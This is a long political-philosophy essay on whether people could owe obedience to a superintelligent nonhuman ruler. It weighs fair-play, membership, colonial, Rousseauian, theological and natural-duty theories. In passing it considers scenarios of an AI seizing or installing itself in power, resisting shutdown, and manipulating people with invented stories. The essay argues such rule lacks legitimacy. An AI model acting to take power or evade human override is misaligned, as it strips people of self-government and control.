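Rost tests these requirements on a superintelligence with much less power than a supervising ruler. It has a limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must renew its mandate periodically. He assesses it for legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility, freedom from domination, respect for local decision-making and resilience, and finds structural failures in four of the six. Better institutions might prevent it from gradually taking over local decisions and keep the whole system from collapsing if it failed. But he thinks legitimacy and freedom from domination would require new political theory. When an official has too much power, people can restrict the office or replace the official, but neither remedy addresses the gap in ability between a superintelligence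 and humans.

He also thinks ordinary safeguards would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can question its governors and replace them. Both checks depend on someone being able to judge the bank's performance. If nobody can judge a superintelligence's performance, there is much less point in questioning it or threatening to replace it.

One might object that Rost's criteria come from democratic theory and were bound to count against a being that nobody can understand. He answers that they give varied results for human institutions. Central banks largely pass the test of accountability, while algorithms that assess offenders for sentencing partly fail the test of legitimacy. This shows that the criteria distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could have passed. His better answer is that the failures reveal an assumption political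 theorists had no need to examine while all rulers were human, and that theorists can now ask whether to keep it.

His conclusion about legitimacy also depends on how much of the ruler's reasoning people need to follow. He expects a superintelligence to reason in ways nobody could follow even with full access, because it would lose its advantage if it reasoned only as humans do. But people can often check a solution they could never have found. A ruler might search through millions of possible water laws by methods nobody understands and propose one that every farmer can assess. This would reduce the problem of justification but not the problem of domination, since the ruler could still impose a different law whenever it liked.

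The oxen suggest that members need not have comparable minds, but whether they can have such unequal power is a separate question. A farmer who owns the only dam in the valley might attend all her neighbors' funerals and never have withheld water. She would plainly be a member of the community, and her neighbors would owe her what neighbors owe each other. But they would hesitate to vote against her on the water board, and only her good nature would protect them if they did. Dworkin might not object, because he allowed differences of rank as long as everyone's interests counted equally. On Pettit's stricter view, she and her neighbors cannot be equals until somebody else has some control over the dam.

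A superintelligence could offer its neighbors similar control by giving them the means to shut it down. Rost warns that a formal power to override it would matter little if people could not use that power in practice. If they could use it, they would have much better reason to regard the superintelligence as an equal member of their community, but the superintelligence would then govern only as long as they let it.

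## Human and divine rulers from outside the community

People have often lived under rulers from outside their community. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought this made little difference to their duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that conquered people consent to obey a conqueror who lets them go about their business. Locke did not count mere submission to a conqueror as consent, and few philosophers would now side with Hobbes. But when the conqueror governs well, it is harder to explain why its new subjects should not obey. Philosophers have debated this question for annexed territories, colonies and God, and only some of their arguments apply to a superintelligence.

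### Annexation by a just state

In *Boundaries of Authority* (2016), Simmons imagines that the United States moves its southern border several miles into Mexico, gives everyone living there American citizenship and governs them fairly. Anna Stilz, in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees with him that the new citizens would have an important complaint. Equal citizenship and good government do not answer it, because the United States imposed its rule on them without their agreement.

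The example comes from a longer dispute between the two. In *Democratic Authority and the Boundary Problem*, Simmons (2013) argued that a theory cannot put state boundaries in the right places if it considers only how states are organized and ignores their history with their subjects. His targets included "democratic Kantians" such as Stilz, who think people can respect one another's freedom only by submitting to a common legal order, because without one the stronger impose their own idea of justice on everyone else. They also think the law must define equal rights for all, through a procedure that considers everyone's interests equally and gives a voice to everyone the law coerces.

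The United States could meet all these conditions after moving the border. The annexed villagers would have the same rights as people in Texas, including the right to vote. They would therefore seem to owe the United States obedience from the day of the annexation, just as they had owed it to Mexico the day before. Simmons treats this result as refuting the theory.

Theories of fair play and membership don't have this result. The villagers would not yet identify with American society, as Horton requires of members, and whatever they owed their neighbors for following the local water rules would not change. Democratic Kantians can also deny that people owe obedience to a coordinating or providing ruler, since such a ruler gives them no vote. A supervising ruler is closer to Simmons's example because it leaves elections and courts in place. Like the villagers, people under a supervising ruler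 could complain that a power had placed itself above their institutions without asking them. They would also have a complaint that the villagers lack, since nobody could vote against the ruler, while American citizens can vote against their government.

Stilz replies that Kantians need not accept the annexation. Their theory begins with each person's right to make her own decisions without being subject to others, including the decision about which political unit to belong to, as long as it is compatible with other people's freedom. A state may therefore incorporate unwilling people only when this is essential to securing the freedom of others, and Americans can be free without ruling any Mexicans. By contrast, an anarchist who lives among other people and refuses to recognize any state endangers their rights, because those rights need institutions to define and enforce them.

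She adds that if an unwilling minority could form a separate unit that was stable and at least minimally just, others should let it do so. A socialist whose allies are scattered across a capitalist country may not have that option. On this account, the people of an island with decent courts could refuse to join a global order under a superintelligence, even if everyone else welcomed it. A dissenter living in a city full of the ruler's supporters, like the socialist, might not be able to form a separate unit.

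A superintelligence might have a better argument from necessity than the United States does. If the islanders ran a laboratory that could start a pandemic, and no human institution could supervise it safely, other people's freedom might depend on the superintelligence controlling the laboratory. That would not justify controlling the islanders' inheritance law as well.

Simmons's own theory avoids the problem by requiring each subject's consent. Stilz objects that, on this theory, someone in Liverpool who never consented to British rule has the same complaint as the Indian subjects of the British Empire, although the Indians' complaint seems much stronger. She thinks theirs is stronger because they were deeply alienated from their government and could have governed themselves without endangering anyone's freedom in Britain. If she is right, the case against a nonhuman ruler is strongest where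 people could run their own affairs tolerably well.

### Takeovers that would increase justice

Simmons's example involves two just states, but a superintelligence would probably claim to govern more justly than the state it replaced. Taylor's *Territorial Jurisdiction* considers "ideal takeovers", in which one state takes control of another's territory without violence and then governs it justly. Taylor thinks a state's right to its territory depends on how well it does justice, which might seem to let a better-governed neighbor take over any imperfect country.

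Taylor avoids this by comparing states with people who threaten others. An attacker loses some of his rights against harm, but only in proportion to the threat. If breaking his finger would stop him, nobody may break his arm. Similarly, a country that protects basic rights but distributes wealth unfairly is not liable to annexation. If a country fails to protect basic rights only because it is poor, its neighbors should send help instead of taking over. But annexation may be proportionate when a state routinely violates its citizens' basic rights.

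But if the takeover would make a country more just, it is not obvious what injustice would count against it. Taylor's answer depends on how much the natural duty of justice demands. He imagines that justice would be best served if everyone voted for an Equality Party, but many people vote for a Sufficiency Party, which aims only to ensure that everyone has enough. These voters could do better, but forcing them to would be seriously unjust. Similarly, Taylor thinks citizens may refuse a takeover that would improve their institutions, as long as refusing violates nobody's basic rights and does not prevent institutions from coordinating people.

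This argument applies to a superintelligence with little change. However much better it was at justice than a human parliament, people could reject its rule for the same reason they could vote for the second-best party. Taylor's comparison with the broken finger also gets stronger as the outsider becomes more capable. A poor human state may be unable to help its neighbor without sending officials to take charge, but a superintelligence could design a tax system or build a hospital without taking over the government, so it would need to explain why such help was not enough.

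### What time can change

A government can be legitimate after a wrongful takeover or illegitimate after a justified one. Taylor discusses a case from Stilz in which the Allies occupy Germany in 1945, but the United States then turns its zone into another American state, with full rights for the Germans living there. Keeping the territory would have been wrong even though the occupation was justified. A superintelligence that seized power to stop a nuclear war might be in the same position. People could have had good reason to follow its emergency orders, but it could still have to return power to them once it was safe to do so.

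A wrongful takeover followed by good government is the harder case. Mikalsen (2020), in *The Irrelevance of History*, argues that a state's right to rule depends only on whether it now enables people to interact on terms of equal freedom. On his view, past wrongs remain wrongs but do not affect this right. He also holds that subjects have a duty to obey a legitimate government. The villagers on the new American side of the border might then owe obedience to a government that had wronged them by taking over.

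In a working paper on political justification, Teng Li objects that theories of this kind let a state "whitewash" an unjust territorial gain by benefiting the people it annexed. Li thinks a state's justification must depend partly on whether people actually accept it, as well as on the quality of its services. The objection is especially serious for a superintelligence, because a ruler that cured malaria in its first month could use that benefit to whitewash almost any injustice in how it took power.

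Time probably makes some difference, however. Simmons thinks that rights to wrongly taken land can survive indefinitely and pass to the owners' descendants. Stilz tests this with the English kingdom of Mercia, which Vikings conquered more than a thousand years ago. On Simmons's view, an amateur genealogist who proved that he was largely of Mercian descent would apparently still have some claim, perhaps to a symbolic piece of land or an apology. Stilz finds this hard to believe, because the Mercians' descendants now live quite different lives and have no interest in restoring the kingdom.

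The Mercian case shows at most that an old claim can fade, not how a new duty to obey could arise. On the fair-play principle, such a duty could arise quickly. If the annexed villagers dug an irrigation canal under American water law and relied on one another to take only their legal shares, they could owe one another that restraint within a season, no matter who moved the border. Becoming members of the new polity would take longer, perhaps generations.

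Both processes could occur under a nonhuman ruler. But the duties that arise from the canal cover only what people do together, and the passage of time alone does not give them a duty to obey the ruler.

### Benevolent colonial rule

Colonial powers enslaved people, burned villages and took land, and these crimes are enough to condemn most historical colonialism. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), Lea Ypi asks what else is wrong with it, so that her answer also applies to a colonial government that treats people kindly. She concludes that colonialism creates and upholds a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation.

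The terms of an association can be unequal in two ways. One side may have imposed the rules on the other when the association began, or the rules themselves may not give everyone an equal say. An empire that granted its colony full political rights would correct the second fault but not the first.

Ypi compares benign colonialism to a second forced marriage. A woman's parents have married her to a man who drinks and rules the household harshly. They admit their mistake, end the marriage and force her to marry someone richer, more handsome and more sophisticated. The second husband is better, and it may be good that the first marriage is over. But her parents have again decided whom she will marry and how she will live, so they have wronged her in the same way. Ypi allows that good results might sometimes outweigh this wrong, but they cannot remove it, because it does not consist in bad results.

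The comparison raises the question of why ordinary states are any better, since few citizens agreed to join them either. Ypi answers that citizens are more like children in a family. Children don't choose their parents, but they eventually take charge of the household and look after the older generation. A nonhuman ruler probably differs most from a human state in this respect, because a child born under a permanent superintelligence would never take charge of anything the ruler had decided to keep for itself.

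It is also why the subjects of a superintelligence would find it hard to escape inequality in the way some colonies did. Ypi thinks that France no longer wrongs the people of Guadeloupe and Martinique, former colonies whose residents are now French citizens and send representatives to the National Assembly and the Senate. By contrast, some formally independent African countries remained dependent on France in almost all economic and political matters. She cares whether people share control of the rules, not whether the former ruler has left. A superintelligence that makes law by itself has no assembly in which its subjects could take seats, so it would have to create one and accept the result when it lost a vote.

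Ypi's definition of colonialism requires one people to subjugate another, so it does not cover a superintelligence. But she places colonialism in a larger family of associations, including apartheid, that deny their members equality and reciprocity. A nonhuman ruler could belong to this family without being a colonial power. Unlike colonial governments, it would not place one group of humans above another. Its claim to superior ability would also be true, whereas the colonizers' claim was usually a pretext. But Ypi's argument does not depend on the colonizers being wrong about their abilities, since the second husband really is more sophisticated.

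Van Wietmarschen (2018), in *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism*, describes an objection to Ypi from Laura Valentini, who asks whether colonialism denies equality to individuals or to a group that can act collectively. If the victims are individuals, an empire that gives everyone an equal vote seems to do nothing wrong except impose its rule, and most states have also imposed their rule on someone. If the victim is a group, a people without common institutions might not count as one. This difficulty is smaller when the ruler is a superintelligence, at least as long as it makes the law alone, because every individual then lacks an equal say. If only groups can be victims, humanity as a whole may not qualify, because it has never had a common government, but a town whose elected council the ruler had abolished would.

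A superintelligence might try to avoid the charge by offering people a treaty. Ypi, following Kant, thinks that groups who come into contact have a duty to seek fair terms of association. People who refuse a fair offer may be acting wrongly, but the other side may not force them to accept. The offer also must not exploit their ignorance. British officials and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs give up "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text, they give up only "the government over their land" and keep the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, a power close to what the British thought they had acquired.

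Any treaty with a superintelligence would carry this danger even if both sides read the same words, because the superintelligence would foresee consequences that people could not. Some colonists negotiated in better faith. Ypi cites William Penn, whose agreements with the Lenape and Susquehannock relied on mediators who understood both sides' customs. Human negotiators might similarly need an independent AI to explain what they were signing.

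People under colonial rule could still owe it to one another to obey some laws, such as quarantine rules during an epidemic. But fairness can also require people to disobey. In 1930, Indians broke the British salt laws together in the campaign for independence, and many went to prison. An Indian who hoped to enjoy independence but left the risks to others had some reason to feel he was not doing his part. Subjects who had agreed to resist a nonhuman ruler might likewise owe it to one another to share the risks.

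### Rousseau's lawgiver

An outsider can also give people laws without ruling them. Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that finding the best rules for a society would require "a superior intelligence" that understood all human passions but felt none of them. Its happiness would not depend on us, but it would still be willing to concern itself with our happiness. He added that it would take gods to give people laws.

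Rousseau's human substitute was the lawgiver, a rare individual who designs a people's institutions. Rousseau allowed the lawgiver to be a foreigner, as he noted was the custom in most Greek cities. But only the people can enact the laws, and they cannot give up this right even if they want to, because nobody can be sure that a proposal expresses the general will until the people have freely voted on it. The lawgiver must not govern either. Rousseau's model was Lycurgus, the legendary founder of Sparta's laws, who gave up the throne before he began work on them.

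Rousseau's lawgiver is an attractive model for an AI adviser. If the town that shares an aquifer asked a superintelligence to draft its water limits and then adopted them by vote, the households would have made the limits their own. They would owe compliance to one another and nothing to the adviser. Rousseau even thought that being an outsider was an advantage for a lawgiver, since an outsider has fewer interests at stake.

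His theory is stricter about what adoption requires. He held that a people who simply promise to obey cease to be a people, because "the moment a master exists, there is no longer a Sovereign". The town therefore could not use one law to make all the adviser's future proposals binding. He allowed that a ruler's commands can pass for the people's will if the people are free to object and do not. A coordinating ruler might come close to being a lawgiver if a majority could strike down any of its rules. A supervising ruler is almost the reverse of a lawgiver, because the people draft the laws and the ruler can block what they enact.

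Freedom to object also depends on the consequences of objecting. If the adviser operated the only desalination plant in the region, a town might approve its proposals for fear of losing the water. Rousseau wanted to keep the lawgiver out of government partly to prevent his private aims from spoiling his work. As a similar precaution, the adviser should not control anything the voters could not do without.

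Lycurgus also differs from a superintelligence in that, according to Plutarch, he left Sparta and never returned. The Spartans had to interpret and live with his laws by themselves. An AI adviser would probably stay and propose improvements. If it sent the town forty amendments every week and each turned out well, people would soon approve them without reading them. Their votes would still be free, but it would become hard to say that they had made the laws their own. They could limit this by considering proposals only once a year, though some bad rules would then stay in force longer.

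The most troubling part of Rousseau's account is how the lawgiver persuades people. Rousseau thought people could appreciate good laws only after living under those laws had changed them. The lawgiver can use neither force nor argument, so he has to persuade "without convincing". According to Rousseau, this is why the founders of nations attributed their own wisdom to the gods. But if people vote for a law because they falsely believe a god wrote it, it is not obvious that they have adopted the actual law. A superintelligence could probably invent a more effective story than any ancient founder, but it has less excuse, because it could let the town try the new limits for two summers. Residents could then vote again, knowing from experience what they were choosing.

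### God and the right to be obeyed

God is the outsider whose knowledge and power most exceed our own. Paul wrote that "there is no authority except from God", a verse that shaped Christian thinking about obedience for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Christians living under wicked rulers came to qualify this claim. As early as the fourth century, John Chrysostom distinguished the office of ruler, which God had ordained, from the person who held it. Similarly, an argument that the world needs some superintelligent coordinator would not show that any particular AI was entitled to the job.

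This tradition rests on the assumption that God's authority needs no explanation. In *An Essay on Divine Authority*, Murphy (2002) questions the view, common among believers and atheists, that if God exists, humans must have an obligation to obey him. Murphy calls this the "authority thesis" and argues that none of the usual arguments establishes it, whether they appeal to God's perfection, theories about the nature of morality, ordinary moral principles or even Scripture.

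The argument from perfection is the most relevant to a superintelligence. According to this argument, a being who knows everything, can do anything and is perfectly good must have the right to command us. But authority requires the command itself to be a reason to act, and God's knowledge does not make his commands reasons any more than a doctor's expertise makes her instructions reasons. His goodness guarantees that he will not tell us to do anything wrong. His power allows him to give us new reasons by rewarding obedience or changing our circumstances, but a rich man can also give us new reasons by offering money. We could therefore always have good reason to do as God says without his command being that reason.

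Defenders of divine authority can reply that it comes from what God has done for us. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, argues that children owe some obedience to parents who have given them life and cared for them, and that people owe far more to God, who created them and keeps them in existence. Locke similarly argued that human beings are God's workmanship and therefore his property. If either argument is right, God has authority even though perfection alone would not give it to him.

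Murphy also rejects arguments from moral principles of this kind, and Swinburne's has an evident weakness. A man whose sister gives him a kidney owes her his life. He ought to thank her, and to help her if she falls ill, but she does not acquire the right to tell him whom to marry. Swinburne's defender could answer that a kidney is a small gift compared with existence, and that someone who receives everything from another is in a different position from someone who receives a great deal. This answer is hard to test because nobody has ever received everything from another human being.

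If Murphy is right that perfection does not give God a right to obedience, a superintelligence's superiority to humans could not give it one either, since it would know less than God, have less power and be less certainly good. Swinburne's reply does not do much to support a superintelligence's claim to obedience. A providing ruler might keep people alive, as God is supposed to, but it did not create them. If making something gave its makers a right to its obedience, the superintelligence would have to obey humans, or at least the engineers who built it.

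Murphy's own solution is that God has authority over people who submit to him. A believer is then like a recruit, whose officers may give her orders only after she has enlisted. But a recruit may decide not to enlist, whereas Murphy thinks people have decisive reasons to submit to God. He thinks anyone who refuses is at least irrational, and at times he suggests that refusing is morally wrong. Traditional believers will say that God's authority never depended on anyone's submission. But if refusing to submit is wrong, the practical difference between the two views may be small.

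One could try to argue in the same way that people have decisive reasons to submit to a superintelligence because it is so much wiser than they are. Believers can submit without reservation because a perfect being will never give a bad command. People could not have this assurance about a superintelligence, even after it had governed well for decades. Its record might give them good reason to accept its rules about flood defenses, where they could see the results, while keeping the right to change their minds. On Murphy's model, it would have no authority over them until they accepted its rules, and one farmer's decision to submit would not bind the farmer next door.

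## Whether existing states do better, and what other duties remain

A farmer who has never submitted to a superintelligence may doubt that he owes it obedience, but he has probably never submitted to his present government either. A supporter of rule by superintelligence could build an argument on this comparison:

1. Neither fair play nor membership gives people a general duty to obey a nonhuman ruler.
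2. Neither gives people a general duty to obey any existing state.
3. Therefore, as far as fair play and membership are concerned, a nonhuman ruler has no weaker a claim to obedience than existing states have.

This parity argument concerns a general duty to obey, one that covers the whole body of law. Farmers under a coordinating ruler can owe one another restraint in using a river, and people under a supervising ruler may owe one another obedience to some local laws, but these duties cover much less than that. The comparison is fair only if existing states face the same test. If a superintelligence must justify obedience to every law, it isn't enough for a democracy to justify its taxes for defense. It would also be unfair to object that nobody owes fair play to the superintelligence itself, since on Hart's account citizens owe it to one another, not to their government.

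### Philosophical anarchism

The claim about existing states comes from philosophical anarchists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) notes that not every anarchist wants to abolish the state, though some do, and Gerard Casey calls all states "criminal organizations". Simmons thinks that philosophical anarchists' doubt about the state's authority usually just removes any strong moral presumption in favor of obeying it. A philosophical anarchist might therefore pay her taxes because they keep a hospital open, but ignore a licensing rule that protects nobody.

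Robert Paul Wolff thought that the idea of authority itself led to this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people's primary obligation is to be autonomous, which he described as "the refusal to be ruled". Anyone who accepts that someone else has a right to be obeyed fails in this obligation. If Wolff were right, it would make no difference whether the ruler was human. But his argument seems to rule out promises too. A woman who has promised to drive her neighbor to the airport is no longer free to decide that morning whether she feels like going. This problem led even Simmons to call Wolff's argument a "failed attempt".

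Simmons argues that nobody has yet found a satisfactory basis for a general duty to obey. His conclusion depends on facts about actual states and the people who live in them, so whether it is true could vary between states and over time.

On fair play, Simmons compares most citizens to Nozick's resident, whose neighbors set up a broadcasting scheme around him. He sees no important difference between having a scheme built around you and being born into one. He thinks few citizens knowingly and willingly accept the benefits. A whole society also cooperates only in the loose sense that public rules guide people's behavior in ways that benefit everyone, whereas neighbors who dig a well together share a plan. Simmons thinks the principle of fair play is plausible because we have cases like the well in mind, and he sees no good reason to extend it to millions of strangers who happen to follow the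 same rules.

Klosko and Dagger deny that a scheme has to be so small or its members so aware of it. Their replies could show that citizens owe it to one another to pay taxes for defense and drive carefully, but the replies give much less support for a duty to obey the rest of the law.

Klosko accepts that fairness is not enough on its own, so he adds a natural duty of justice and an appeal to the common good. Skeptics answer that several unsatisfactory principles hardly make a satisfactory theory. Combining principles doesn't help if they are unsound, but it may help if each is sound and covers too little. If fairness supports taxes for defense, and some other principle supports courts, a state could justify more of its law by using both. A superintelligence could also combine principles, so this approach does not by itself give states an advantage.

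Horton's broader objection to philosophical anarchism is that people could not give up the idea of political obligation and leave political life more or less as it was. He thinks that unless they could still speak credibly of "our" government, they would have to rethink their political relations completely. This may be too pessimistic, since tenants speak of "our landlord" without thinking that they owe him anything beyond the rent. But citizens often mean more than that by "our government". If Horton is right that identifying with a government helps to create obligations, a state whose citizens identify with it does better than a ruler whose subjects regard it as they would a landlord.

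### Failing the same test

A state and a nonhuman ruler could both fail to create a *general* duty to obey, even if many more people had obligations under one than under the other.

Even on Simmons's strict view, a democracy may contain some people who understand what their fellow citizens contribute and willingly accept the benefits. It may also have officeholders, who Rawls thought were bound by fairness, and immigrants who have sworn to obey its laws. If a fifth of the population had such obligations, the state would fail the test but still do better than a ruler under which nobody had any.

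On fair play alone, though, some nonhuman rulers might do better than some human governments. A coordinating ruler that used water bills to credit the neighbors' restraint could have more people knowingly taking part than a large democracy does.

States can also change. Harry Beran proposed that they openly ask their members to accept or refuse an obligation to obey. People who refused could emigrate, form a new state with others who agreed with them, or move to a territory reserved for dissenters. This probably would not make everyone's consent voluntary, since a person might accept only because the dissenters' territory had no work for her. More modest reforms could help with fair play and membership. A state could leave more decisions to towns small enough for people to see what their neighbors contribute, and it could give long-term residents a vote.

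A nonhuman ruler could make some similar improvements, such as publishing its principles and leaving gaps in the law for local boards to fill. Other failures are harder to correct. A providing ruler could make its subjects depend on one another's restraint only by withholding water it could easily supply, which would be perverse. A coordinating ruler could let a majority change any of its rules, but it would then be closer to an adviser or a civil servant than to a ruler. A state can usually get closer to justifying obedience while remaining a state, whereas a nonhuman ruler would often have to give up some of its power. A superintelligence that became a fellow member would no longer be a nonhuman ruler in the sense used here.

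Even if an existing state and a nonhuman ruler were equal on grounds of fair play and membership, they could differ in other ways. A philosophical anarchist can think that no government has a right to her obedience and still prefer one she can vote out. The parity argument also doesn't show that anyone may replace a government. If a man owes the mayor no obedience, it doesn't follow that a stranger may take over her office.

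A supporter of AI rule might reply that fair play unduly favors whatever scheme already exists. Calvin Normore calls it "a powerfully conservative principle", because people may have to support a scheme that benefits them even if another would have benefited them more. But people can do their part in a scheme and still campaign to change it. A taxpayer who thinks a superintelligence would run the hospitals better can pay this year's taxes while trying to persuade others.

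### The natural duty of justice

A just superintelligence might have a better claim to obedience on some ground other than fair play or membership. Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with "just institutions that exist and apply to us", and to help establish just institutions that do not yet exist, at least if this requires little sacrifice.

On its face, this duty suits a benevolent ruler well. It does not require the ruler to bear burdens or belong to a community, and it applies even if no one has to restrain themselves for the ruler to produce its benefits. The duty to establish just institutions could demand more. If a superintelligence would govern more justly than any parliament, people might have to help it gain power.

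The usual objection is that the duty to support just institutions does not tie anyone to a particular state. If New Zealand and France both have just institutions, the duty seems to bind a New Zealander equally to both. Rawls tries to prevent this by limiting the duty to institutions that "apply to us", but rebels can also write laws and announce that they apply to everyone in the country. Claiming authority over people does not obviously give them a duty.

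Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, answers with the example of a man who divides a cake equally among his five children. Calvin, the boy next door, claims a slice because the rule gives each child an equal amount, but the rule covers only the man's own children. It may still be just if Calvin's parents have already given him some cake. Principles of justice can be limited in the same way. New Zealand's tax and welfare systems exist partly to do justice between the claims of people who live there, so those people are insiders and must accept the systems' decisions. A Frenchman is normally an outsider, who only has to avoid undermining the systems.

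Waldron thinks outsiders do have this lesser duty. In 1985, French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbor, killing a man. Officials in France then obstructed the investigation, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. The officials had not promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had hardly benefited from them, so Waldron thinks neither consent nor fair play can explain why the obstruction was wrong.

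The limits on principles of justice also need a defense, because a rich country could use those limits to ignore everyone else. Waldron takes his defense from Kant, who thought people living side by side have a duty to establish common laws, since otherwise even well-meaning neighbors will fight over what is just. People come into conflict first and most often with those nearby, so they must settle those conflicts first. As their dealings spread, they may have to extend the law or rethink it.

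*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that Waldron confuses the duty of justice with the duty not to harm people, and that his distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless fair play supports it. Maltais, in *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, accepts that natural duties give people a weaker tie to their own state but thinks this helps the theory. The dispute matters less for a superintelligence that governs the whole planet, because everyone would then be an insider, including the Norwegian who admired Portuguese law.

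If several organizations offer to do justice in the same place, people need to know which one to support. Waldron says the organization they support must be just, effective and "legitimate", by which he means only that there is a good reason to choose it over its rivals. If one is already dominant and nobody challenges it, that is usually reason enough. Otherwise people might choose the strongest organization or the most popular one.

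A superintelligence could easily meet the last two conditions, since it could dominate every rival. Waldron accepts that a just organization can impose duties on people in this way, but Simmons does not. Simmons imagines an institute in Montana that helps philosophers, distributes its benefits fairly and demands dues from philosophers elsewhere. He thinks they owe it nothing. Waldron agrees, but only because justice does not require anyone to give philosophers special help. He thinks we might have to pay if the institute helped homeless people who were not getting what justice entitled them to, and no other organization was dealing with the problem.

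His reply makes obedience depend on the importance of the work, not on anyone's relationship with the organization. It is persuasive about homelessness, but sending a check to an institute is a much smaller commitment than letting it make our laws. Waldron himself says that justice also concerns how political power is distributed, and that most of us think institutions are just only if people can vote on their disagreements. If so, a ruler that fed and housed everyone but gave nobody a vote would still not be fully just, and the natural duty might not bind people to obey it.

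### Whether people need a voice

Kant seems to have thought that people must obey whoever is in authority, even if the ruler acts unjustly. In *Liberal Loyalty*, Stilz (2009) uses Kant's argument for having a state but does not accept this conclusion. Like Rousseau, she holds that only a democracy can create political obligations. A review for the Carnegie Council calls this the more controversial part of her argument.

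The case for giving people a voice in making the law is less clear when the ruler is not human. A superintelligence with no farm, family or religion would not impose one neighbor's idea of justice on another. Thomas Christiano, another natural-duty theorist, points out that people are fallible and tend to give their own interests too much weight. This is also less of a problem if the ruler has no interests of its own.

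Even under an unbiased ruler, however, people need a voice. Christiano thinks they also have an interest in being treated as equals whose judgment counts. If a perfectly impartial judge decided every family's holidays, the families could still object that the decision was theirs to make. The same is true of laws on inheritance or education, about which people disagree even when nobody is biased. A supervising ruler could partly meet Stilz's requirement by letting people decide these questions, but each veto would take away some of their voice.

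Other natural-duty theorists begin with more urgent needs. Christopher Heath Wellman bases political obligation on the duty to rescue people from danger when it is easy to do so. He thinks only general compliance with a single set of rules can protect people from the violence they would face without a state. This argument supports obeying a ruler that keeps the peace, as long as the ruler needs people's compliance to do so. A superintelligence that could protect everyone whether or not they obeyed would not need it, so Wellman's theory would support obedience to a weak peacekeeper more than to a very powerful one.

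Stilz also has to explain why citizens should support their own democracy instead of a better one. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Liberal Loyalty*, she compares citizens to the players in an orchestra. Many people value music, but the players owe special loyalty to one another because they are making it together. Citizens similarly work out together what freedom and equality mean in their country, whereas under a coordinating ruler they would be more like an audience.

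An orchestra differs from a state in that musicians choose to join it. Stilz replies that people who happen to be near a fire must work together to put it out, even though they didn't choose one another. The reviewer thinks this explains duties in an emergency but not why people in a reasonably just state must support it when they could support a more just one. If that objection is right, Stilz can deny that people must obey a superintelligence that gives them no voice, but she may find it harder to argue that they would be wrong to give it their allegiance.

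### Governing without obedience

These theories assume that a ruler needs people to obey. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time and software prevents them from breaking the rules. If someone tries to steal another person's virtual property, for example, the attempt fails. Laws and punishments are unnecessary, and so is obedience, since people can obey a rule only if they could also disobey it.

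People in Pre-Emptopolis could still ask what gives its designers the right to decide what everyone can do. Lazar thinks they could ask the same about the software if no living designer were in charge. He concludes that the right to govern corresponds to a duty not to resist or interfere with the ruler's governing, rather than to a duty to obey, which was Simmons's view.

The valley's ruler could govern the river like this by fitting every pump with a valve that closed when a farm reached its limit. A farmer then could not take more than his share and would not need to decide whether he ought to, but he would still have to decide whether it was permissible to cut off the valve.

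Lazar calls this kind of case conclusive evidence for his view, but that claim is too strong. A woman snowed in with her baby has a duty not to abandon him, even though she couldn't leave. Similarly, people might have a duty to obey rules they can't break. But that duty would not explain who may install the valves, so Lazar is right that the question of who may govern remains when obedience becomes automatic. A ruler would also find it hard to automate everything. It could deduct taxes without anyone's help, but it would still need witnesses to tell the truth.

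Lazar thinks the right to govern has to come from the governed, through democratic procedures. This would apply even to a duty not to interfere, which is less demanding than a duty to obey and which a superintelligence might therefore seem more likely to deserve. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board. He thinks it has no right to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally, even though its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures seem impeccable. A benevolent ruler that installed itself would lack the right for the same reason. Even if a ruler did have the right to govern, people could resist a particular rule without denying that right.

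The valves would take this option away. Law usually has to be public so that people know what to do, and it leaves them able to disobey openly and ask others to join them. Lazar calls these features "accidental virtues" of law, because they come from its practical limits and not from good intentions. When people could resist a government but don't, they show at least minimal endorsement of it. A ruler that made resistance impossible would lose that evidence of support. Existing states differ greatly from such a ruler, because most still depend on millions of people choosing to comply, whether or not those people have a duty to.

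Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, explain why theories about states are a poor guide to automated decisions. They treat legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers and the people their decisions affect. If automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do, it creates a new relation, which needs its own justification. For example, when American judges used a program called COMPAS to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial, the company behind it, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, a parliament that handed its work to a superintelligence could not assume that the superintelligence would inherit its authority.

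Stone and Mittelstadt find problems with the main theories of state legitimacy. Consent often fails because people do not understand automated systems and cannot refuse to deal with them. Theories of public reason, which require justifications that citizens could reasonably accept, leave many of the relevant questions unanswered. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorization, but they are discussing systems that people design and use. Voters can authorize an official partly because they can later dismiss her, so a vote to install a ruler nobody could remove would be a much more doubtful authorization.

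They also warn against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy. People become less willing to reconsider an institution as it becomes part of daily life. Those who had relied on a superintelligence for water, medicine and schooling since childhood might accept its rule without asking whether it was entitled to govern. Old states have the same advantage, so philosophical anarchists could say that citizens' loyalty to them is no better evidence of legitimacy.

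### Duties that do not depend on the ruler

Even if people have no political obligation to a nonhuman ruler or to the state it replaced, they still have a duty not to harm others. They may not poison a well or set fire to a barn, whether or not a law forbids it, and drivers must still slow down near a school. But this duty gives nobody a reason to give up a harmless hobby that the ruler bans.

People should also keep useful coordination going. As Waldron observes, it is equally just to drive on the left or on the right, but everyone in a territory has to do the same. If the ruler has chosen the right and other drivers keep to it, driving on the left would be dangerous. The reason to keep right is what other drivers are doing, so if everyone in a remote valley still kept left, a visitor should keep left there too, whatever the ruler had announced.

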